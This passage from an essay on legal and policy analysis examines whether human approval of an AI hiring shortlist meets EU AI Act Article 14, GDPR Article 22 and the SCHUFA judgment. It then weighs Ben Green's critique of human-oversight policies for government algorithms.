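A recruiter who acts only on source-based reasons might have most of the abilities that Article 14 lists. Without opening an application, she could know the system's record for different groups of applicants, understand automation bias and be free to reject the shortlist. The article requires that people be able to override the system, not that they examine each case. But it also says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. If the system wrongly ranks April last because of her race, the recruiter won't learn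 of it from a good overall record. So her approval may fit the wording of the list but not the purpose of the article. Courts haven't been able to settle this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is clearer about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, it forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An approver who only knows that the system is usually right hasn't verified the match.

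Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidance that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a person's approval isn't enough to avoid this rule if it is only a token gesture. The person should have the authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which a recruiter who considers only the system's record doesn't do.

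In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. This resembles the chain of referral that left the support colleague without the answer he needed.

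The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when an employer's recruiter approves the output of the employer's own system. But its reasoning seems to apply there too. A recruiter with only source-based reasons draws strongly on the ranking, because she considers nothing else about the applicants. Her approval therefore probably wouldn't take the decision outside Article 22.

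The decision can still be legal, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Source-based reasons are least adequate when an applicant does this, because a reviewer who tells April that the system is right 90% of the time has told her nothing about her application.

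Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to Douglas's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), people can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The recruiter could easily explain that the system's role was to choose the names, but she couldn't give the main elements of the decision without knowing why the system chose those names. Douglas doesn't trust software such as LIME to explain the system's choices, and thinks the right is workable only for models simple enough to read. An employer could instead have a person decide on grounds she can state, and use the system only to find evidence for her.

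### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, would doubt that better rules for approvers can solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the staff who use the algorithms.

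Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the proposal and reject it.

One reply is that people would oversee AI better under better conditions. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received money and feedback. Jain and colleagues found a display that helped people without making them over-rely on the system, but it added four percentage points and stopped helping as people gained practice. Green could fairly answer that an agency shouldn't assume its own arrangement works. He isn't asking agencies to give up on human oversight in every case. A test with planted errors would provide the kind of evidence he wants, and an agency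 whose reviewers missed most of the errors would have to find another safeguard.

One could also reply that people do more than catch errors. A judge who hears a defendant gives him consideration, and an official who handles complaints can learn facts the algorithm never received. Green's evidence counts less against these roles, because they don't require people to outperform the algorithm at its own task. But they do require time and contact with the person affected, which an official who has to approve 300 cases a day doesn't have.

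A third reply is that Green's reviewers would face the approver's problem on a larger scale, because a committee that decides whether an agency may use an algorithm can't verify all the algorithm's future outputs either. This is true, but the committee is in a much better position than the engineer. It decides once about a whole class of cases, so it can spend months on the decision, pay for 299 expert checks and ask how the supplier trained the system. It would have to repeat much of this work whenever the supplier replaced the model. If these reviews cost more than the algorithm saves, the agency has a good reason not to adopt it.
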